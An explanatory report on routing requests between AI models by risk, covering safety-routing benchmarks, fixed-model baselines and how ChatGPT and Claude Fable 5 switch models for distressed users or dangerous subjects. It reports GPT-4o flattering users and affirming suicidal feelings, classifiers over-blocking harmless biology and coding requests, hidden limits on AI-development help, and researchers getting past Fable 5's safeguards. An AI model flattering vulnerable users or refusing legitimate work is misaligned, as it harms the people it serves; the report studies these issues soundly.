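Only B is worth escalating. A router that ranks requests by their probability of failure would put A first, because A is ten times as likely to fail. B would be worth escalating even if its chance of failure were as low as about 1 in 1,600. For a request as dangerous as B, the router hardly needs to estimate difficulty, but it must recognise how much harm a failure could do.

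The result depends on the figure of 1,000, which someone has to choose. *RADE* prices only harms that can be defensibly priced, such as a mistaken refund or wasted staff time. For severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, it sets a maximum probability that can't be exceeded to save money. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example of how a price alone can fail. A small model costs $0.0006 per request and falls 0.001 short of the required quality, while a large model that meets the requirement costs $0.015. A penalty of $2 per unit of missing quality adds only $0.002 to the small model's cost, so the system still picks it.

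An operator that counts only its own refunds and fines will underestimate the harm to users and other people. *RADE* argues that the harm figures should cover everyone affected, that the operator should not set them alone, and that the limits on severe harm should hold within each affected group. The paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that routers can estimate severity well enough.

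A statistical limit could apply to serious failures alone. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes limiting the probability that an error's severity exceeds a threshold. Uddin, Khider and Bauer's method works with any yes-or-no definition of safety, so an operator could label a request unsafe only when the small model's error would be serious. But limiting rare harms this way requires very large samples. To support a limit of 1 serious failure in 10,000 with δ = 0.1, the operator would need at least 23,025 graded requests with no serious failures. Uddin and Bauer's calibration set for GSM8K had about 1,100. Mandatory escalation is therefore more practical for most severe harms, provided the large model handles those requests better.

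## Choosing a model for harmful requests: two benchmarks

The right response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, and a model's size is a poor guide to how reliably it refuses, so the larger model is not always the better choice. SafeRoute chose which guard model would check a text, whereas two studies from October 2026 examine routers that choose which model answers, with safety as one of the aims. In one study, a new router of this kind clearly outperformed earlier routers. In the other, a safety router offered little benefit over a single well-chosen model when the requests involved an unfamiliar kind of harm.

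### Rankings by usefulness and by security

*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRouterBench, a benchmark of 38,869 requests. About half (19,882) are ordinary tasks, such as mathematics problems and exam questions, scored for usefulness. The other 18,987 test what the paper calls security, which means refusing a harmful request or resisting a malicious instruction. Twelve openly available models, with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered every request at 12 length settings. Eleven settings told the model to stay within a limit, ranging from 10 to 4,000 tokens, and the twelfth gave no instruction about length. A router can therefore choose from 144 combinations of model and length setting.

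The two rankings differ widely. Foundation-Sec-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Cisco built for security work, came first on security and ninth on usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B, which is more than three times as large, came fourth on usefulness and ninth on security. An operator who escalated harmful requests from Foundation-Sec-8B to Qwen3.5-27B would make the product less safe by this measure. Kassem and colleagues found the opposite with Mistral-7B and GPT-4o, where the small model was the one that complied with harmful requests, so an operator has to test the particular pair of models.

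The benchmark defines "security" broadly. Only 5,500 of its 18,987 security requests ask directly for something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack. Others test whether a model leaks personal information, agrees with stereotypes or follows misleading examples planted in the prompt. About 2,000 ask the model to predict a person's income from census data, and the benchmark counts a correct prediction as secure. A model could therefore rank first overall without being the best at refusing to help with a crime.

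The best limit on answer length also depends on the goal. Qwen3-Coder-30B's usefulness rose from 10.4% at the shortest limit to 79.4% at about 4,000 tokens, but its security score peaked at 120 tokens, where usefulness was only 40.5%. A refusal takes only a sentence or two, but a mathematics problem may need pages of working. A longer limit also leaves more room for harmful detail if the model complies.

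### How SCRouter combines the two goals

Most routers predict a single quality score for each model. SCRouter, the router that Zhang and colleagues built, predicts usefulness and security separately. A small classifier reads the request and estimates the probability w that it is a security request. The router then calculates, for each combination of model and length,

quality = (1 − w) × predicted usefulness + w × predicted security

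score = (1 − μ) × quality − μ × predicted cost

and picks the combination with the highest score. The operator sets μ between 0 and 1 to say how much cost matters.

Suppose model A has a predicted usefulness of 0.90 and a predicted security of 0.50, while model B has 0.60 and 0.95, and both cost the same. For a request about algebra with w = 0.1, A's quality is 0.86 and B's is 0.64, so A answers. For a request about making a weapon with w = 0.9, A's quality is 0.54 and B's is 0.92, so B answers. The choice switches from A to B at w = 0.4. A router that gave the two goals equal weight on every request would always pick B, so the algebra request would go to the less useful model.

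SCRouter also has to allow for answers that hit the length limit before they are finished. It estimates the chance π that an answer will finish, and predicts each kind of quality as

π × (quality if finished) + (1 − π) × (quality if cut off)

An answer to a harmful request is often still safe when it is cut off, whereas half a solution to an equation is rarely useful. For example, an answer with an 80% chance of finishing within the length limit might score 0.9 for usefulness if finished and 0.1 if cut off, for an average of 0.74. Its security score might be 0.9 if finished and 0.8 if cut off, for an average of 0.88. Short limits therefore reduce scores less on security requests, so SCRouter can use them for those requests to save money.

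### Results on familiar and unseen sources

Zhang and colleagues scored routers on a scale where random choice gets 0 and an oracle router gets 100, averaging over a range of costs. They tested the routers on held-out requests from the benchmark's own sources and on 2,753 requests from other sources. The table shows three of the rival routers and two versions of SCRouter, which differ in the size of the text encoder (the component that turns a request into numbers).

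| Router | Familiar sources, all requests | Familiar, security only | Unseen sources, all requests | Unseen, security only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter, largest encoder | 60.9 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| SCRouter, medium encoder | 60.5 | 70.9 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| R2-Router | 48.0 | 39.1 | 15.6 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear version) | 39.2 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| MIRT | 32.0 | 17.6 | 7.3 | −15.4 |

Of the routers compared with SCRouter, R2-Router does best on familiar sources. It is also the fairest comparison, because it chooses among the same 144 combinations and uses the same encoder as the largest SCRouter, whereas MIRT can choose only the model and not the length. SCRouter leads R2-Router by 32.9 points on security requests but only 3.5 on ordinary ones, so nearly all of the improvement comes from treating security separately. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two predictors into one, SCRouter's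 overall score dropped from 60.9 to 49.9, barely above R2-Router's.

On unseen sources, R2-Router did no better than random choice on security requests, and MIRT did worse. SCRouter kept a large lead but lost about a third of its security score. The main cause seems to be the classifier that sets w, which recognised 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from unseen ones. SCRouter treated the remaining quarter much like ordinary requests, so it could send a harmful request to a model chosen for its usefulness. Better predictions of security would not help with these requests, because the classifier gives them a low w.

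A larger encoder did not make the router more robust. In another test, Zhang and colleagues left out each of the 15 training sources in turn and tested the router on the omitted source. The version with the smallest encoder (4 million parameters) had the highest average score, 54.9. A router of that size could easily run on a phone and choose a tier before any text left the device.

### Choosing the fixed model

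SCRouter's scores use random choice as their starting point, but few operators choose models at random. The realistic alternative to a router is a single model that has done well in tests, known as the fixed-model baseline. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how researchers pick that model and how much their choice affects conclusions about routing.

A researcher can pick the baseline model in two ways. One is to choose the model that did best on the training data and then score it on the test data, as an operator would have to. The other is to choose the model that did best on the test data. Li and colleagues use the second method in LLMRouterBench, where the baseline is the model with the highest average accuracy "in hindsight". This gives the baseline an advantage over the router, which has to make its choices before anyone sees the test results.

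Picking the baseline in hindsight can only make it look better. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove that the measured gap between an oracle router and such a baseline is too small on average. Bhatti and Vaddina split the unfair advantage into two parts:

advantage of hindsight = luck in the test sample + loss from choosing on different data

The first part arises even if the test requests are the same kind as the training requests. Two equally safe models will rarely get the same score on a small test, and choosing between them after seeing the scores means choosing the luckier one. This part shrinks as the test grows.

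The second part comes from distribution shift, and a larger test doesn't remove it. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of requests about weapons and 50% of requests to reproduce copyrighted text, while model B does so for 20% of each. An operator who has seen only the weapons requests will choose A, and if copyright requests then arrive, half of A's answers will be harmful. A researcher who picks the baseline from the copyright results will choose B and report a harm rate of 20%. The router will then appear to have failed unless it does as well as B, even though an operator without the copyright results couldn't have known to choose B.

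### Two models and an unseen category of harm

Bhatti and Vaddina measured this advantage on results from HELM Safety, a public benchmark in which 44 models answered the same 393 harmful requests. Two language models had judged the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge marked it as harmful. The researchers sorted the requests' seven categories into five groups. They trained the router on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

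The router uses the words of a request to predict how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, then sends the request to the model with the lowest predicted risk. The table gives the resulting harm rates for pools of different sizes. The first three rows are averages over 200 random draws of models.

| Models available | Fixed model picked in hindsight | Fixed model picked on training data | Router |
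|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.082 |

With two models, the router gave 223 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. That is 36 more than the hindsight baseline's 187, but 7 fewer than the 230 from a model that an operator could have picked. Whether the router looks like a failure or a small success therefore depends on which benchmark is used.

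The bottom row shows an extreme case of the problem. For each test group, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, so the hindsight baseline had a harm rate of zero and even a perfect router could only have tied with it.

These figures use a baseline chosen separately for each test group. Li and colleagues choose one model for the whole test, which leaves less room to benefit from hindsight. With categories held out, the advantage was 2.2 to 8.4 percentage points using their baseline, depending on the number of models, compared with 4.5 to 11.3 using a separate baseline for each group.

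Most of the advantage of hindsight comes from the unfamiliar categories. When Bhatti and Vaddina divided the same requests at random, so that categories could appear in both training and testing, choosing between two models in hindsight gained only 0.3 points. The model picked on training data was the less safe one in 6% of these tests, by 4 points on average, compared with 21% of tests and 20 points when they held out whole categories.

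The random division also changed the conclusion about routing. The router could now recognise the category of a request from similar training examples, and the AUC of its risk predictions rose from 0.65 to 0.86. With two models, it beat even the hindsight baseline by 2.4 points. A safety router may therefore help an operator whose users keep making the same kinds of harmful request, but only if the router's training data includes those kinds.

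### A router that rarely routes

The router's 7-in-1,000 advantage over the realistic baseline is weak evidence for choosing a model request by request. In 91% of the two-model tests, the router sent every test request to the same model as the baseline. This share was above 80% with three or five models and 60%, or three of the five test groups, with all 44. The median difference between router and baseline was exactly zero.

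This happened because the researchers let the training data determine how closely the router should follow its own predictions. The risk score for each model is

λ × predicted risk on this request + (1 − λ) × the model's average predicted risk

At λ = 1 the router follows its prediction for each request, and at λ = 0 it always uses the model with the lowest average risk. Suppose models A and B have average risks of 10% and 15%, but for one request the router predicts 30% for A and 12% for B. It picks B at λ = 1. At λ = 0.2 the scores are 14% for A and 14.4% for B, so it picks A, even though A's predicted risk for this request is more than twice B's.

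When the researchers tuned λ for categories missing from the training data, the tuned value was zero for every test group with three, five or 44 models. With two models, it was zero for four of the five groups and 0.2 for the other. The predictions were too weak to be worth following. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that, with two models, a router at λ = 1 would need an AUC of about 0.79 to match the fixed model picked on training data, well above the 0.65 it achieved.

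Even when the router departed from the baseline, it usually sent every request to the other model. A rule that picked the model with the lowest average predicted risk achieved 98% of the router's gain in two-model pools and all of it in larger ones. The comparison was therefore mostly between two ways of picking a single model. Lu and colleagues saw a milder form of this in ordinary routing, where the leading routers favoured models that were strong overall, even on hard requests for which correct answers were spread more evenly among the models.

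Routing by weak risk predictions could do the most damage on the riskiest requests. In simulations with artificial risk predictions, Bhatti and Vaddina looked only at requests that the router moved away from the fixed model. Moving a request raised the harm rate by 0.7 percentage points where an average of 8% of all models' answers were harmful, and by 33 points where 57% were.

### Other data and other judges

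The HELM result is sensitive to the copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 393, and to the choice of judge. Holding out whole categories instead of dividing the requests at random increased the advantage of hindsight by 4.1 points, but by only 1.1 points once the copyright requests were removed. With all 44 models, the advantage was 11.3 points when either judge could mark an answer harmful, and 1.2 points under the GPT judge alone. It was more stable with two models, at 3.0 points under the GPT judge and 4.3 under the Llama judge.

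Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the two-model test on other collections of harmful requests. The table shows the four on which a router could reduce harm by choosing between the models. The last column compares the advantage of hindsight with a perfect router's possible gain over a fixed model picked on training data. HELM's figure is slightly higher than in the earlier table because it comes from a separate run.

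| Data | Models | Advantage of hindsight, random division | Advantage, whole groups held out | Share of a perfect router's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 44 | 0.3 points | 4.5 points | 57% |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 40% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 0.02 points | 0.5 points | 12% |
| HarmBench | 19 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 3% |

The advantage rose with unfamiliar groups in all four, but it was large only on HELM. Before looking at AIR-Bench, the researchers had predicted an advantage of at least 2 points there, but they found about half a point. Three of the seven collections passed the statistical test they had set beforehand. In three of the other four, some models never gave a harmful answer, so picking the wrong model could make little difference.

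Hindsight made no difference for LLMRouterBench's full pool of 20 small models, because an operator using the training data would have picked the same model as Li and colleagues did. The finding that routers add little to a good fixed model therefore holds for that pool. Bhatti and Vaddina did not run the same check on the 13 larger models that Li and colleagues compared with GPT-5.

Routing may improve safety even less for agents. AgentDojo tests models that use software tools to carry out tasks while exposed to harmful instructions placed in emails or web pages. A perfect router that picked the model before the task began would have lowered the harm rate by at most 2 percentage points compared with a fixed model picked on training data. The safest configuration already had a harm rate of 0.2%, so routing could hardly improve on it. These results don't show how much a router could reduce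 harm by choosing among several models with different weaknesses.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Picking one very safe model can mean more refusals of harmless requests, which a harm rate doesn't measure. In the HELM data, the model with the lowest harm rate gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the harmful requests, compared with about 34% for an average model. But it refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model and ranked 37th of 44 for avoiding such refusals. The test for these refusals uses 250 safe prompts that a cautious model might mistake for dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a stalled program.

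The exact rank is uncertain because the two judges often disagreed about what counted as a refusal, and their top five models for this measure had only one in common. Still, a product that used the lowest-harm model for everything would probably turn away more people with legitimate questions. Nurses, security researchers and novelists have ordinary reasons to ask about poisons, break-ins or violence.

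This is an argument for routing, because a router could send only the suspicious requests to the cautious model and let a more helpful one answer the rest. But the router has to tell the two kinds apart, and SCRouter's classifier mistook 13.3% of ordinary requests from unseen sources for security requests. Some of those might go to a model chosen for its refusals, or have their answers limited to 120 tokens when they needed 1,000.

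SCRouterBench doesn't measure how often this turns a harmless question into a refusal. Its ordinary requests come mainly from exams, mathematics problems and general instructions, and few are likely to sound dangerous. It doesn't score answers to its security requests for usefulness, so a blunt refusal of a harmful request does as well as one that points the person to help.

### SCRouter and the fixed-model baseline

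Bhatti and Vaddina's results raise the question of whether SCRouter beats one well-chosen model. Its headline score is not enough to tell, because a good fixed model already closes much of the gap between random choice and the oracle. The table shows how much of the gap such a model closes in three other tests, with both shares measured from random choice. The first row gives harm rates, where lower is better, and the other two give accuracy.

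| Test | Random choice | Fixed model | Router | Oracle router | Gap closed by fixed model | Gap closed by router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, two models (Bhatti and Vaddina) | 33.2% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 15.7% | 58% | 62% |
| Four ordinary tasks, eight small models (Shihab and colleagues) | 48.4% | 69.9% | 71.9% | 92.0% | 49% | 54% |
| LLMRouterBench, 20 small models (Li and colleagues) | 48.8% | 68.0% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 45% | 54% |

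The shares in the first row are approximate because they combine results from two slightly different calculations. The second row uses the best fixed model for each task, picked on separate data, and the third uses LLMRouterBench's hindsight baseline.

In the second row, the fixed models alone achieve 49% of what is possible. The router achieves more than half, closing only 9% of the remaining gap. Shihab and colleagues also calculated how much of the improvement could be due to having tried several routers. After allowing for that, they could not rule out that the best policy they checked was no better than a fixed model.

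SCRouter was tested only against other routers, so its 60.9% could be a large improvement on the best fixed model or none at all. Zhang and colleagues write that the best fixed combination of model and length is "well below" the oracle for every kind of request, but it could still beat SCRouter, which is itself 39 points below the oracle. They give no score for the fixed combination, and the paper's appendix lists only the models, the sources of the requests and the scoring rules.

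A researcher could make the missing comparison without collecting new answers from the models, because the benchmark already includes a score for every request under all 144 combinations. This would mean picking the best combination on the training requests at each cost level, then scoring it on the test requests. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend this procedure for all safety routers, and also recommend reporting which kinds of request were missing from the training data. They looked for earlier safety-routing studies to rescore this way but found none that had published results for each request.

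SCRouter would be expected to do better than a fixed model on SCRouterBench, which tests two goals in roughly equal numbers. The rankings show that a model can be good at one and poor at the other, so a fixed model has to compromise, while a router can choose a different model for each request. Bhatti and Vaddina's main test has only one goal, to avoid harmful answers, and a single cautious model can do well on it. In live traffic, harmful requests are likely to make up far less than half of the total. A fixed model chosen for usefulness would therefore lose less on the average score, which would also give less weight to the harmful answers it let through.

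The two studies also differ in what they count as unfamiliar. SCRouter's unseen requests come from new sources but cover the same nine kinds of security as its training data. Bhatti and Vaddina removed whole categories of harm, which is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this when they left out one training source at a time, because most of their security sources cover a kind of request that no other source does. In that test, SCRouter scored 50.5 to 54.9, depending on the encoder, compared with 34.7 for the best rival. This is good evidence that SCRouter handles unfamiliar requests better than other routers do, but these scores also use random choice as their baseline.

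A single model may be too easy a baseline to beat on mixed traffic. An operator could instead use two fixed models, a useful one for ordinary requests and a cautious one for requests that a classifier flags. Commercial products already switch models by risk in roughly this way. If such a switch did as well as SCRouter, the predictions for 144 combinations would add little beyond savings on length.

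Results on ordinary tasks suggest that a simple switch could capture much of the benefit of routing. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares 14 models on 294 requests of seven types in three languages. An oracle router answered 31 more requests correctly than the best single model, and a table listing the best model for each type of task accounted for 19 of those 31. But the table was fitted to the same answers on which it was scored, so it benefits from hindsight, like the baselines in *False Floors*. An operator who built such a table from past requests would probably gain less.

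## Routing by risk in ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI and Anthropic both openly choose models by risk, but in opposite directions. OpenAI has moved ChatGPT users who seem distressed to models meant to treat them with more care. Anthropic moves Claude Fable users who ask about certain dangerous subjects to a less capable model. All the models in this section run in data centres, so the evidence doesn't apply directly to small models in phones.

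### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models under one name. In the system card, a document on the models' abilities and risks, OpenAI describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router bases its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this".

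OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals from real use, including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Only the last measures whether an answer was right. User preferences have the same weakness as RouteLLM's votes, because a user may prefer an agreeable but harmful answer.

When a ChatGPT user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model answers further questions. The same question can therefore go to a weaker model in the evening than it did in the morning, regardless of its difficulty or risk. Apple plans instead to pause Siri's advanced requests when a user reaches a limit.

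Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a replacement for a menu of models that he called a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users had taken GPT-5 for a single model and disliked losing control over which model they used. Some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Within days, OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and raised usage limits, and it brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users. The complaints don't show how often the router chose badly, because many users were also upset about losing GPT-4o, which even perfect routing would not have restored.

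### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it more flattering, and it sometimes affirmed destructive feelings, including suicidal ones. According to The Decoder, people who saw the chatbot as a friend seemed especially vulnerable. OpenAI withdrew the update.

That September, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations (Willison, 2025). It decides message by message, and each switch is temporary. Turley compared this to sending hard questions to a reasoning model, and said the goal was for every answer to follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

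Users objected that ChatGPT made these switches without notice, even when they had chosen GPT-4o, and that it applied them too broadly. OpenAI had first described the system as a safeguard for "acute distress", but one user found in tests that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Other users reported similar results. The tests are good evidence that such switches happened, but not of how common they were in ordinary use. Some critics found the practice patronizing and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

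Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This is a poor substitute for a notice, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. In the same tests, questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered a switch, so asking "which model are you?" might bring in a different model from the one that wrote the previous reply, and the answer would then name the wrong one.

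There is still a case for switching models without asking the user. A person in crisis may be unable to choose the model that would help them most, and may prefer one that agrees with everything they write. A notice in the middle of such a conversation could also feel like a rebuke, though Turley did not give that as a reason.

OpenAI presented both mechanisms as provisional. It planned to merge the fast and reasoning models into a single model "in the near future", which would remove the need for the GPT-5 router to choose between them. Turley called the safety routing a test. OpenAI has since moved to the GPT-6 series, so these descriptions from 2025 may not fit ChatGPT in December 2026.

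### Why Claude Fable 5 hands requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic says that a model this capable could give attackers "uplift", meaning help towards serious harm that they couldn't get elsewhere. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, therefore check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal from Fable.

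Many of the flagged requests are dual-use, meaning the same question can come from a researcher or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic decided to block almost all biology requests at launch, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

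The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let q be the share of people sending a given request who mean harm, B the benefit of giving a harmless person the stronger model's answer instead of the weaker one's, and H the extra harm a malicious person could do with it. The stronger model should answer only if

(1 − q) × B > q × H

If H were 10,000 times B (an invented figure), the stronger model should answer only when fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of the people asking mean harm. It would then make sense to block a request that is almost certainly innocent. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that are blocked a "safety margin", and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

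Some evidence from before the launch suggests the cybersecurity classifiers worked. In one outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

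### What Anthropic told users at launch

In the launch post, Anthropic said it would send flagged requests in three areas to Opus 4.8 and tell users each time it did. The third area was distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

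The list left out a fourth restriction, on requests about developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user", as Fortune (2026) quotes the document. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

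The system card disclosed the policy, but users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. A developer whose training code ran badly would not have known whether the cause was an ordinary error or the hidden limit. Everyone doing similar work therefore had reason to doubt their own results, and they far outnumbered the people whose answers were limited.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Willison quotes its apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and its promise that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as those about biology and cybersecurity already did. Developers whose software calls the model through the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

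### Narrowing the safeguards

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

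Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. When requests for tasks like these fall back to Opus 4.8, any protection therefore has to come from that model's own safeguards rather than its lower ability.

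The broad biology classifier caused more everyday annoyance. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the over-blocking as a running joke and reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, describing harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

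Anthropic reports that the revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but it has described that figure in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in its testing across its products. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, it applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose there had been 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 from harmless questions of this kind and 100 from professional research. After the revision, 150 fallbacks would remain under the first description and 235 under the second, because all 100 research requests would still fall back.

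Neither version of the figure shows how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate. Missing more dangerous requests would also reduce fallbacks, so the reduction is an improvement only if the miss rate stayed low.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards and expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of that drop comes from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways to exploit them. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much more accurate the classifier became.

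### The rules for Fable 5.2

The current version dates from November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only Fable has the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that allow its general release. Organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

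In most of Anthropic's applications, the model that takes over from Fable 5.2 depends on the subject. Anthropic's Opus models have their own fallbacks, which the company describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Model the user chose | Flagged cybersecurity request goes to | Flagged biology request goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
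| Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough to receive the biology requests that Fable can't answer, but it restricts Opus 5's help with cyberattacks and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. The routes in this table therefore depend on the subject of the request, and a single ranking of models from weak to strong would not explain them.

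According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, users see a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, whereas ChatGPT's safety routing lasted for one message. A student whose question about toxins triggers the switch will also get the weaker model when they next ask for help with an essay, unless they switch back first.

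The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore lose access to Fable because of text that somebody else wrote. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they decide what to do next.

False alarms can also cost users money. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before the answer began. It now charges for such blocks in biology, distillation and AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says its false-positive rates are lowest in those categories. A biologist who pays by usage may pay for both the blocked request and the Opus answer, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching.

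### Telling which model answered

Anthropic's promise to inform users covers its own applications. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves, and without it a flagged request returns a refusal. If they set it up, they decide what to tell their customers, so a person using another company's product built on Fable may never learn that Opus wrote the answer.

Developers could also miss the switch to Opus. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide from launch day, explains that a response normally contains a marker where one model takes over from another. There is no marker when an earlier message has already moved the conversation to Opus, because no switch happens within the new response. The reliable record is the list, in the usage data, of the models that worked on each response. Software that logs only the model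 it requested will record Opus's answers as Fable's. In a session with several agents, only the agent whose request triggers a refusal moves to Opus, so two models can contribute to one piece of work.

This caused trouble for outside testers in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. They also had to choose between counting Opus's answers, which would measure what a customer would receive, and counting fallbacks as failures, which would measure Fable with its safeguards but without Opus's help.

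The choice made a large difference on some tests. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With fallback to Opus 4.8, it got 93.18% right and came second. With refusals counted as failures, it got 55.56% and came 94th. Opus correctly answered 37.6% of the questions in Fable's place, which is about 40% of the right answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, the choice changed the score by only 0.22 points.

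A low average rate of fallback can therefore hide a very high rate in particular fields. Anthropic's launch figure was under 5% of sessions, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of its tasks. But Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so biologists hardly had access to Fable 5 even though most customers had it almost all the time.

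On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined rate of 22.0%. They also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but the combined rate implies that Opus took over on only about 15%, so the figures may cover different sets of tasks. The 22.8% rate doesn't measure Fable 5's performance on the full test, because the tasks it did alone include less science and security work.

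Some organisations didn't test Fable 5. Anthropic required everything sent to the model to be stored for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation declined to expose its secret test questions.

Anthropic's results give another estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance, because Anthropic can compare Fable with Mythos, which outside testers without access to Mythos can't do. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a scientific test in the same series, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

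### Distress and misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic move risky requests in opposite directions because the requests can cause harm in different ways. A bad answer could hurt someone in distress, so their request should go to the model most likely to give a good one. A less capable model may be safer when someone wants to build a weapon, because a good answer could help them do it.

Under the earlier rule, a request is escalated when w(p_L − p_S) > c, and a distressed user and a would-be attacker differ in w, the weight given to an error. Suppose the large model's chance of being right, p_L, is 0.9 and the small model's, p_S, is 0.5. For the distressed user, w might be 10, so the left side is 4, a strong reason to escalate. For the attacker, w is negative because a right answer does harm. If w is −10, the left side is −4, and the request should not go to the large model even if the call is free.

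A router that estimates only difficulty estimates p_L − p_S, or something close to it, and this is 0.4 for both requests. A better estimate can't distinguish them, because they differ only in the sign of w. The system needs a separate judgement about what a right answer would do, so OpenAI added one alongside its existing router and Anthropic added one in its classifiers.

Even a perfect reading of a dual-use request may not reveal whether answering it would do good or harm. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can send identical questions about growing a virus. Anthropic's verification programmes address this by using information from outside the conversation about who is asking and for which organisation. However, researchers without the backing of an approved institution remain on the weaker model.

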